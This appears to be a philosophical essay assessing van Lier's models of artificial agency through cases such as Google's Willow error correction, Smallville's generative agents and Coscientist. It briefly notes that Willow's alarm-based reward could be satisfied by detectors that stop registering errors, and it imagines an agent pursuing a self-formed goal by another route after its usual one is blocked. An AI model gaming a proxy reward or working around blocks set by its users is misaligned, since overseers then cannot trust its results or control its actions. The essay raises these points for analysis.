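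His rules adapt Hesse's account of analogy. We may infer that the AI system has some property of a human testifier if three conditions hold:

- The two have similar observable features.
- In the human case, those features produce or ground the property.
- No known difference between the two would prevent the same thing from happening in the AI system.

Suppose two AI systems recommend different settings for an experiment. If they were human experts, a physicist would compare their track records, ask whether other experts agreed, and consider whether either had a bias. These checks provide evidence about which expert is more likely to be right. AI systems also have track records and biases, so Bell concludes that the physicist can use similar checks.

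Bell also shows how to repair an analogy, using Amber Ross's work on AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. Patients reasonably defer to doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, so it may be reasonable to defer to such systems too. One condition for deferring to an expert is that laypeople have not done the reasoning themselves. Bell points out that the obvious counterpart for AI, that no person and no program whose workings people understand has done the task, would let people defer to the system on a trivial task they had not bothered to do. He recommends returning to the human case to find what the first version left out. Ross's own version requires that nobody has done the task at the scale the AI system will.

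Bell's third condition is easiest to meet when we know least about a system, since it excludes only known differences. One difference Bell lists may matter more than he thinks. Human experts can suffer for their mistakes, and most AI systems can't. A metallurgist with a good record on steel might refuse to advise on ceramics for fear of looking foolish, whereas a program with the same record may recommend a setting for ceramics just as readily. A good track record may therefore be a poorer guide to a program's performance on unfamiliar problems than to a human expert's.

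Bell acknowledges that the analogy is less helpful for questions about a system's internal make-up, such as what kind of training a language model needs for its answers to be trustworthy. It also seems to have little to offer for quantum error correction, where the program changes the settings or corrects the qubits rather than making claims for people to believe.

### Applying the three features

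Van Lier's theoretical model is her simplest. She first chooses the domain of agents, since she already suspects that some AI systems belong to it. She then looks for regularities broad enough to cover people, animals and AI systems, and adopts List and Pettit's three features (representing how things are, requiring them to be a certain way, and intervening when they are not). Finally, she checks which existing systems fit.

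On her reading, the error-correcting system has all three features, at least in simulation. It detects whether noise has affected a qubit, so it represents how things are. It has learned which operation should follow which error, which she counts as the second feature. It also carries out the operation.

The second of these claims is the least certain. Knowing what to do about an error is a skill, and a system can have a skill without requiring anything to be a certain way. The requirement that qubits be free of errors may belong only to the engineers who trained the network. Even when a system clearly has a goal, we may misidentify it. The program on Willow gets its reward for keeping the number of alarms low, which is easier to measure than the number of uncorrected errors. But detectors that had stopped registering errors would also produce few alarms, so Google's researchers measured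 the remaining errors separately and confirmed that those had fallen too. An engineer would need to know which of these two goals to attribute to the program, but can't determine this from the three features.

The optimisation algorithm in a self-driving laboratory has the first two features but lacks the third. It has a statistical model of how the results depend on the settings, and a target to improve, such as the strength of an alloy. It can't heat or mix anything itself, but it can trigger the robotic platform, so van Lier concludes that the laboratory as a whole could count as an agent.

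That conclusion depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose a student runs the same algorithm on a laptop and carries out every experiment it suggests. By the same reasoning, the laptop and the student together form an agent, and the student is also an agent alone. Some people would say instead that the algorithm intervenes through the student, as a surgeon may operate through a remote-controlled robot, in which case the algorithm alone has all three features. We can't settle this with List and Pettit's features, because we can apply them only once we have decided what the system is.

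### Is the model too broad?

Van Lier anticipates an objection that many people would make, that any model on which a laboratory is an agent must be too broad. They could add that a thermostat attached to a radiator also has the three features, because it registers the temperature, has a setting, and turns on the heat when the room is too cold. These critics may be relying on a Gricean or analogical model that requires other features. If so, they can make that model explicit. They can also propose different regularities that artificial systems could satisfy in principle, although no existing system does. Such a model could guide research by giving engineers features to aim for.

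This is a reasonable reply, but it supports the critics more than the broad model. Engineers whose laboratories already have all three features can't use the broad model to decide what to build next, so only a narrower model can guide them. Making both models explicit also doesn't show which is better. Supporting a narrower model would require evidence that the systems it includes share a property, beyond meeting the condition for inclusion, that the excluded systems lack.

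The experiment on Willow provides some evidence of this kind. The processor detects and corrects errors whether or not the learning program is running, so by van Lier's standard it has the three features in both cases. Google's researchers deliberately disturbed several of its settings. Alarms became more frequent without the learning program, but with it they stayed below their initial level except briefly when a disturbance was too fast. The program also lowered the errors left after correction by 24 per cent on average. After a sudden jump in the strength of one pulse, it took about 130 rounds of learning to adjust.

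A narrower model could therefore require that an agent change how it acts when its actions stop having their usual effects. A tenant passes a similar test when someone rewires the radiator, while a simple thermostat fails it. The disturbances on Willow included sudden jumps and slow waves, and affected different kinds of settings in different places. The program coped with nearly all of them, so someone who had seen it recover from one could have used the narrower model, but not the broad one, to predict that it would recover from others. The narrower model's limits are also easy to find, since the program can adjust only the settings on its list and could not fix a broken refrigerator.

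The same test applies to other narrower models, such as the view of some philosophers that only living things can be agents. They might point out that an animal looks for food when it runs short, while a laboratory that runs out of chemicals stops. This is a real difference in behaviour, but engineers could remove it by building a laboratory that orders its own supplies. The philosophers would then have to accept the laboratory as an agent or find another difference. If they insisted that it could behave exactly like a living thing and still not be an agent, no observation of its behaviour could support their model, and the dispute would be partly about the meaning of the word "agent".

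Van Lier herself soon favoured a narrower model. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also from 2023, she argued that AI researchers should reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) proposed a theoretical model under which the best language models of the time were not yet agents.

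### Modelling the concept

Van Lier's fourth strategy, conceptual modelling, deals with differences in what people mean by "artificial agency". She calls the four strategies the Four-Fold Framework.

She adapts a method that Arianna Betti and Hein van den Berg developed for the history of ideas, in which a concept has a stable core and variable margins. Some writers, for instance, use "artificial agency" for states and corporations. The core is roughly the same as when scientists apply the concept to AI systems, because in both cases people have constructed something that can act for itself. The margins differ, since people construct a state by acting together but an AI system by building and programming it. A state acts for itself by making decisions, while what an AI system can do for itself depends on how autonomous it is.

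To find out what scientists mean, van Lier suggests taking a definition from one paper on automated research, dividing it into a core and margins, and using a computer to search other papers for similar uses. The researcher then reads the results, revises the model and searches again. Questionnaires could supplement the search. She describes the procedure but does not carry it out.

She starts with Ried and colleagues' definition of deliberating agents. Such agents act on their environment and make their own decisions, in the sense that they develop their own patterns of response and nobody has programmed them to take particular actions in given circumstances. This excludes the thermostat, because the manufacturer decided what it should do at each temperature. It probably includes the laboratory, because nobody decided in advance which alloy it would test on the ninth day. With the definition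 stated, two people who disagree about whether the laboratory is an agent can check whether they disagree about how it works or only about which definition to use.

A search can't establish which definition of "agent" to use, since it would also pick up careless uses of the word. In reinforcement learning, researchers commonly call any program that chooses actions an agent, including one that plays noughts and crosses. Van Lier argues for the word on separate grounds. She thinks it is a better description than "instrument" of what scientists are trying to build, and that it allows for degrees. The word also affects how people treat a system. We don't blame dogs for what they do, but we keep them on a lead because we expect them to act in certain ways. This effect could also be a reason for caution, since people who hear a laboratory called an agent may expect more of it than it can do.

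The four strategies answer different questions about a self-driving laboratory:

| Strategy | Question | Answer for a self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Gricean | Which capacities does it have, and which would it need next? | It chooses and runs experiments, but does not yet discuss them with other scientists. |
| Analogical | What familiar thing is it like, and where does the likeness end? | Its parts do one job together, as a firm's members do, but only one part makes choices. |
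| Theoretical | Which regularities does it share with all other agents? | If the program and the robots count as one system, it represents its results, has a target and acts to reach it. |
| Conceptual | What do people mean when they call it an agent? | It is probably a deliberating agent in Ried and colleagues' sense, but other definitions may exclude it. |

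## A theoretical model applied to language-model agents

It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use this contrast to introduce their 2024 model, which keeps van Lier's earlier idea that an agent is a system that things can be up to. Nothing is up to an electric door. They would say the same of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because people decided that it should predict them and how it should learn to do so.

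The model describes what limits an agent rather than what makes it free. Three factors always influence what an agent does:

- Its accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual.
- Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways in which it can interact with its surroundings. An agent can add to this set or learn to use parts of it in new ways.
- Its external environment is everything that is not part of the agent.

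The agent's actions change these factors in turn. A cat that knocks over a glass of milk changes the room, learns something about glasses and may discover a new way to use its paw, all of which may affect what it does next. How far each factor can develop depends on the type of agent. For example, bees can draw on one another's history by communicating where they have found pollen, while people can also do so through writing.

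Agents also form new goals. Every autonomous system starts with goals that a programmer or evolution gave it. A capuchin monkey, for example, needs food, and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then try the stone on objects it has never seen another monkey open, which van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count as developing new goals. Such goals arise from the monkey's history and affect what it later learns.

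Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model is meant to capture autonomy as authentic behaviour, meaning behaviour that stems from what the individual has experienced and learned. This is more demanding than the autonomy of a self-driving laboratory, which keeps going without help, or of a single-celled organism, which keeps itself alive but whose response to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is. The model does not aim for the autonomy of a person who lives by rules of her own making, since that seems to require consciousness.

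### Knowing the type and knowing the individual

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call this form of autonomy "indeterminate determinability", a phrase from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Van Lier had already applied it to language models in 2023, in a reply to Luciano Floridi's claim that they are agents without intelligence. Husserl was writing about how we understand other people, whose behaviour we can determine from their character only up to a point. If you know a woman's character, you can say roughly how she would react to losing her job. To know which of the likely reactions she would have, you would have to follow her through her upbringing, education and earlier disappointments.

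Knowing an agent's type isn't enough to predict which of its possible behaviours will occur. For example, someone familiar with cats can list what a bored cat might do, but would need to know a particular cat to expect it to knock over mugs when left alone.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil add that an agent is never fully predictable, because nobody can know everything that an individual has experienced. That is true of cats, but an engineer can keep a complete record of what a program has received and done, and could in principle run an exact copy to see what it will do next. She could then predict the program when nobody else could. Whether the program is an agent presumably doesn't depend on who is observing it, so the idea is better without the claim that agents are never fully predictable. The rest of the idea, that knowing an individual's history improves on predictions made from its type alone,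 is still useful. It also applies to the engineer's copy, which has to include the program's history.

### Two advantages of starting from laws

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give two reasons for working from the top down. Many philosophers tie agency to consciousness or to a living body that maintains itself, and both seem very difficult to build. A model of how agents interact with their environment uses neither concept, so it doesn't exclude machines in advance. Working this way also lets Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid assuming that machines are agents. They first describe how their standard examples of agents, humans and most higher animals, interact with their surroundings, and only then ask whether a language model fits the description.

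The first advantage comes from what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil leave out, not from the direction of their reasoning, since a Gricean modeller could also build a creature without requiring it to be alive. Leaving out consciousness isn't neutral towards someone who thinks agency requires it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil allow for this by making their conclusion conditional. If one accepts their description of agents, and a language model fits it, one can at least argue that the language model is an agent. A critic can reject the description without disputing anything about how the model works.

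### Twenty-five characters in a small town

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main test case a simulated town called Smallville, with 25 characters controlled by ChatGPT. A language model alone controls characters badly. If it is asked only what a student called Klaus should do at a given time, its answers have him eating lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1.

The researchers therefore gave each character a memory. It starts with a paragraph about who the character is, and the program adds everything the character perceives and does, in ordinary sentences. The record soon becomes too long for the language model to read at once, so the program scores each memory:

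score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so after a day it is 0.89. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program scales all three from 0 to 1 and adds them, then passes on as many of the highest-scoring memories as fit in the language model's input.

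Two or three times a day, the program also has the language model draw general conclusions from recent memories, such as that Klaus is devoted to his research. Park and colleagues call these conclusions reflections. Each morning the program plans the character's day in outline, then divides the plan into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan can change if something happens. Reflections and plans go into the same record as everything else, so they influence later behaviour.

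A user gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, 12 others heard about it and five came. Three of the other seven said they had something else to do, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The number of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil find all the parts of their model here. A character's record is its accessible history, the town is its environment, and its repertoire consists of moving, talking and using objects. A guest who accepts the invitation changes its plans for the day, which van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count as forming a new goal. They think a case can be made that the characters are genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues don't claim this. They compare the characters to animated Disney figures and explain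 that they describe them as acting only for ease of reading.

### What the ablations measured

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil support their reading with an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what difference they make. After the two days, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters, asking for instance what they would do if their breakfast were burning. They then had 100 people watch a replay of one character's life and rank five answers to each question by how believable they were. Four answers came from versions of the program. The fifth came from a person who had studied the character's record and replied in its voice. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players:

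| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human author | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude too much from this when they say it proves that the characters are believable because the three factors influence them, and that the illusion breaks when one factor is missing. The version without reflections or plans still did better than the human authors. Park and colleagues ran the full program for the two days and withheld parts of the record only during the interviews, so that every version would have the same past. They expect that this made the differences look smaller than they are, but it also means that nobody saw how a character without plans would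 have spent its day. The experiment didn't vary the environment or the repertoire at all.

The larger problem is that the ratings measure believability rather than agency. The human authors were certainly agents, yet people found their answers less believable than those of a program with no plans. The human authors were playing a part, and the researchers hadn't chosen them for their acting skill, which may explain the lower ratings but doesn't make them any less agents.

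The theoretical model could be tested without an audience. One could start two copies of Isabella with the same paragraph, give them different first days, and put them in the same situation on the second day. If they acted differently more often than two copies with the same first day, their histories would explain the extra differences. Some behaviour in Smallville would probably fail this test, because it came from the language model's training. For example, a character called Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Nothing that had happened to her in the town supported this, so the remark wasn't authentic by the theoretical model's standard.

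### A chemist that starts afresh each time

The second test case is Coscientist, a system built around GPT-4 that works in a real laboratory. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) present it in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. A user types a request, and GPT-4 plans how to fulfil it using four commands, which search the web, run Python code, consult technical documentation and carry out experiments.

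In one test, the researchers asked Coscientist to perform two well-known reactions with the chemicals on a plate. It looked up the reactions, chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program used the wrong name for a function of the robot's heater, so Coscientist consulted the documentation, corrected the program and ran it successfully. Chemical analysis confirmed that both intended products had formed. People had moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Coscientist needed a hint on another task, which was to identify coloured liquids from how they absorb light.

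Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider Coscientist more of a tool than an agent. They say its repertoire isn't adaptive, because it can use only its four modules. It also has no accessible history, because its instructions return to their initial state after each experiment. The reset is a design choice. Coscientist could in principle carry information from one experiment to the next, but a system that only answers requests has little need to.

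They are right about the history, but their point about the repertoire is weaker. One of the four commands runs whatever code Coscientist writes, so even a short list of commands lets it do an open-ended range of things. The heater came out after GPT-4's training data had been collected, and Coscientist learned to operate it by reading about it. Learning to use part of a repertoire in a new way is adaptation by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's own definition. But Coscientist can't keep what it learns, so it would have to look up the heater again in the next experiment.

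### The verdict of 2024

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the best language-model systems of the time were not yet agents, but that the necessary parts seemed to exist. They proposed combining Coscientist's modules with Smallville's memory, and letting the system learn new uses for its modules or write new modules. They argued that such a system should count as a potential case of artificial agency, and thought several might already exist by the time their paper appeared.

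It is less clear why Smallville's characters don't already qualify. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a simulated environment is too limiting because the effects of every possible action are fixed in advance. That isn't quite true of Smallville, where the language model generates an object's new state when a character uses it, for example that the coffee machine is now brewing coffee. More importantly, the theoretical model requires only an environment, physical or not, that affects the agent and that the agent can change. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil need a further condition to exclude the characters. They come closer to one when they point out that the characters often retrieve the wrong memory or only part of one, and doubt that the architecture would work in the open world.

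### Adding a notebook and a box of tools

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mention one earlier system, Voyager, that could already partly make its own tools. It plays the computer game Minecraft and acquires new skills by combining ones it already has. Later research systems do far more in a single run than Coscientist did. Kosmos works for hours by itself, and according to *Speak to a Protein* it reads thousands of papers and runs tens of thousands of lines of analysis code per task. This is a large repertoire, but a long task doesn't give a system a history in the model's sense. A system has such a history only if what it learns in one task affects how it handles a different task later.

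Suppose engineers in 2026 supply what is missing by giving a research agent a notebook, which it reads before every task and adds to afterwards, and a folder where it keeps programs to reuse. On Monday it analyses photographs of cells and writes a program that removes a recurring blur. On Friday it receives new photographs, finds its note about the blur, and runs the program before doing anything else.

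The agent meets the condition about repertoire, since the program was not among the tools it started with. The engineers can delete the folder or cut off the agent's access to a computer, but a cat's owner can similarly limit what the cat does by shutting a door. The condition about the environment also raises little difficulty, because Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count online surroundings as well as physical ones, and the agent changes the files that it will later work on.

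The notebook seems to provide an accessible history, which one can check by deleting it and seeing whether Friday's work changes. But the engineers could copy the notebook into a second system, which would then behave as if it had worked on Monday. They could also write the entries themselves, much as Park and colleagues wrote the paragraphs with which their characters began. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil define the history as what the individual itself has learned and achieved, so the second system arguably doesn't have one, although it does exactly what the first does. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to count any record that guides the system as its history, wherever the record came from. But then authenticity loses much of its meaning, because an agent's whole history could come from somebody else.

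### When a goal counts as new

The hardest question is whether the research agent forms new goals. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton distinguish an agent's end goals from the sub-goals that serve them. People still specify most of AI agents' goals, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and the agents are free to form only sub-goals and plans. Humans and other animals also form and change their end goals.

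Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't distinguish new plans from new end goals, and they include plans among the things an agent may newly develop. If a new plan is enough, a satnav forms a new goal whenever it finds a way round a closed road, and the research agent does so when it decides to remove the blur. If an agent needs a new end goal, even the monkey may not meet the condition, because cracking open unfamiliar objects could just be another way of looking for food. The condition is therefore too vague to test as it stands.

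One could make this more precise by checking whether the new goal survives when it no longer serves the old one. One would feed the monkey until it was full and see whether it still reached for the stone. Suppose the research agent has started a catalogue of blurred photographs. Its users tell it that nobody will analyse any more photographs, but leave it time and computing power to use as it likes. If it continues the catalogue, the catalogue is no longer just a means to better analysis.

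Persistence alone wouldn't show that the agent has a goal, because a scheduled backup also keeps running after everyone has stopped needing it. The users should therefore block the agent's usual way of adding to the catalogue and see whether it finds another. They should also run a copy without the notebook. If the copy also starts a catalogue, the goal probably comes from the training that all copies share rather than from this agent's history.

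A laboratory might not want an assistant that passed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask whether people should build merely self-driven systems, with fail-safes in place, instead of authentic agents. For authentic agents, they suggest putting rules of conduct in the agent's starting description, but warn that too many instructions could stunt its development as an individual.

### What a theorist can derive

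Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil present their work as theoretical modelling in Sarkia's sense, and they do avoid detailed reference to mechanisms. But Sarkia gives most weight to derivation, and there is little to derive from the statement that three factors influence what an agent does. Written as formulas, part of the model would look like this:

action = f(history, repertoire, environment, goals)

next history = g(history, action, environment)

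Volterra's equations describe a similar loop, but he specified how large the effects were, so he could derive the cycles and the consequences of fishing. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil leave f and g unspecified. Their model is therefore compatible with either outcome for two copies of Isabella with different first days: they could grow further apart every day or settle into the same routine by the end of the week.

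Laws can be useful without being so exact. Räz needed only the direction of each effect to prove the Volterra principle. The model of history, repertoire and environment doesn't give the direction of effects, but it implies that two agents of the same type will sometimes act differently in the same situation because their histories differ. However, two copies of Coscientist that did different experiments last week should still act alike today, apart from chance.

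These predictions follow almost directly from the conditions for counting as an agent, so a system that fails them does not count as an agent and cannot refute the model. The predictions are open to refutation only if one first identifies the agents in some other way. If biologists discovered an octopus species whose hunting depended on nothing that any individual had learned, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would have to revise the model or stop calling that octopus an agent. The model is a list of conditions for being an agent, plus one weak regularity. That may be enough to distinguish agents from other systems, which is what they want it for, but it falls well short of Sarkia's scientific examples.

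### The return of the cat

The standard examples are another reason for doubt. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it hard to account for simpler forms of agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly criticize definitions that exclude most animals, but they too start from humans and higher animals. If they had started from companies or insects, they might have put less weight on what an individual remembers.

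Their procedure also resembles one that Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), attributes to most researchers on action, which is to pick systems that are clearly agents, find out what architecture they have, and extrapolate to other systems. If the model depends this heavily on its examples, it may really be an analogy with cats and people.

However, a law can be applied without referring to the examples that suggested it. A physicist may have learned about oscillation from pendulums, but she can calculate a molecule's period without comparing it to one. Similarly, an engineer can delete a notebook and see what changes without thinking about cats. Analogy becomes useful again when someone has to decide what the model's terms refer to. To explain why modules count as a repertoire, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil compare them to a person's tools, which she picks up when she needs them and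 otherwise leaves in the box. This is reasonable, but an analogy may not cover every case. For example, nobody can copy one cat's memories into another, so the example of the cat gives no guidance about copied notebooks.

### Thresholds and profiles

John Symons and Syed Abumusab, whose 2024 paper van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss, argue that agency should be studied in terms of dimensions and degrees, not by looking for a threshold. They consider this approach more realistic and more fruitful, and think that necessary and sufficient conditions for agency hinder our understanding of how language models affect society.

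In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI systems on four dimensions, which are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The four grades make up a system's "agentic profile", and they draw up profiles for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and Waymo's driverless cars. They adapt their autonomy scale from the one for self-driving cars. At its lowest level, a system can act only as the person in charge dictates.

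Chai and Railton profile agents along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva has a low profile because it can't plan, though it swims towards light and finds somewhere on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the floor for dust also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as one keeps its limits in mind. By van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard, the vacuum cleaner probably isn't an agent, because although its map gives it a little history, its goals and repertoire stay as the manufacturer made them.

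Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend their threshold by pointing to how we treat agents. They argue that we rely on machines but don't trust them. If language models were agents like us, we could give them responsibilities, but systems with only some agent-like qualities still need fail-safes.

Their model doesn't support this conclusion, because it classifies cats as agents and people don't give cats responsibilities. How closely people should supervise a system depends on how reliable it is and what damage it can do. Coscientist handles real chemicals, although it has no lasting history. Isabella has such a history, but the worst she can do is spoil a simulated party. A profile is therefore more useful than a threshold for deciding how much supervision a system needs.

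The threshold is also less precise than it looks, because Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't say how long a history has to last, or how much it has to influence, before a system qualifies. Coscientist keeps a history until the end of an experiment, and it used that history to correct its own program. A notebook might last for a week or ten years.

Still, their distinction matters in practice. If a system starts afresh each time, a test of one copy is evidence about every other copy, now and later. Once copies accumulate their own histories, a test shows how that copy behaved at that time, and the company that sells the system may have to keep testing it. This difference is also a matter of degree, because it matters more as the memory grows, but a profile that didn't mention individual history would miss it.

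### Acting, and answering for it

Wong separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of which parts of its behaviour are things it does rather than things that happen to it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model addresses only the first question. When Coscientist analysed a caffeine sample in a remote laboratory, the equipment injected an air bubble along with the liquid. Even if Coscientist had met every condition of the model, we wouldn't know whether the bubble was something it did, as we might say of a careless technician, or something that happened to it.

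Wong also discusses the view that agents must act for reasons, which requires understanding. On this view, a system could have a history, a repertoire and goals without being an agent. He mentions the reply that primitive forms of action may not require reasons or a mind. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil need a reply like this to count many of their animals as agents. A critic who rejects it must also deny that those animals are agents, or show that they understand what they are doing.

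Wong also distinguishes between studying agency as a physiologist would, by looking for the structure that makes action possible, and studying it as a field biologist would, by watching what a system does. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's conditions don't fit neatly into either approach. They don't specify what a memory is made of, but a theorist may have to look inside a system to find out whether it has one. When characters in Smallville said that they had heard about the party, Park and colleagues searched the characters' records for the conversation in which they had heard about it. All the claims about the party were genuine, but 6 of 453 answers about which other characters they knew were invented.

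Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency emerges from social interaction and can't be separated from accountability. They reject the assumption, shared by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil and most AI researchers, that agency is a property of an individual. On their view, whether something has agency can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They warn that companies may have an incentive to present their models as agents, because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque neural network.

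Suppose the research agent's program for removing blur also removes real cells, and a hospital acts on the false results. Whether the notebook influenced the agent doesn't depend on the observer, but who should answer for the error depends on contracts, laws and what people expect of one another. Timaite and Castelle therefore seem to be using the same word as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil for a different property. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can't set the social property aside, because they want their threshold to guide how much responsibility we give to machines. The research agent could meet all their conditions and still be unable to pay compensation, lose its licence or explain itself to a court, so the hospital's lawyers would have to look for a person or company to hold responsible.
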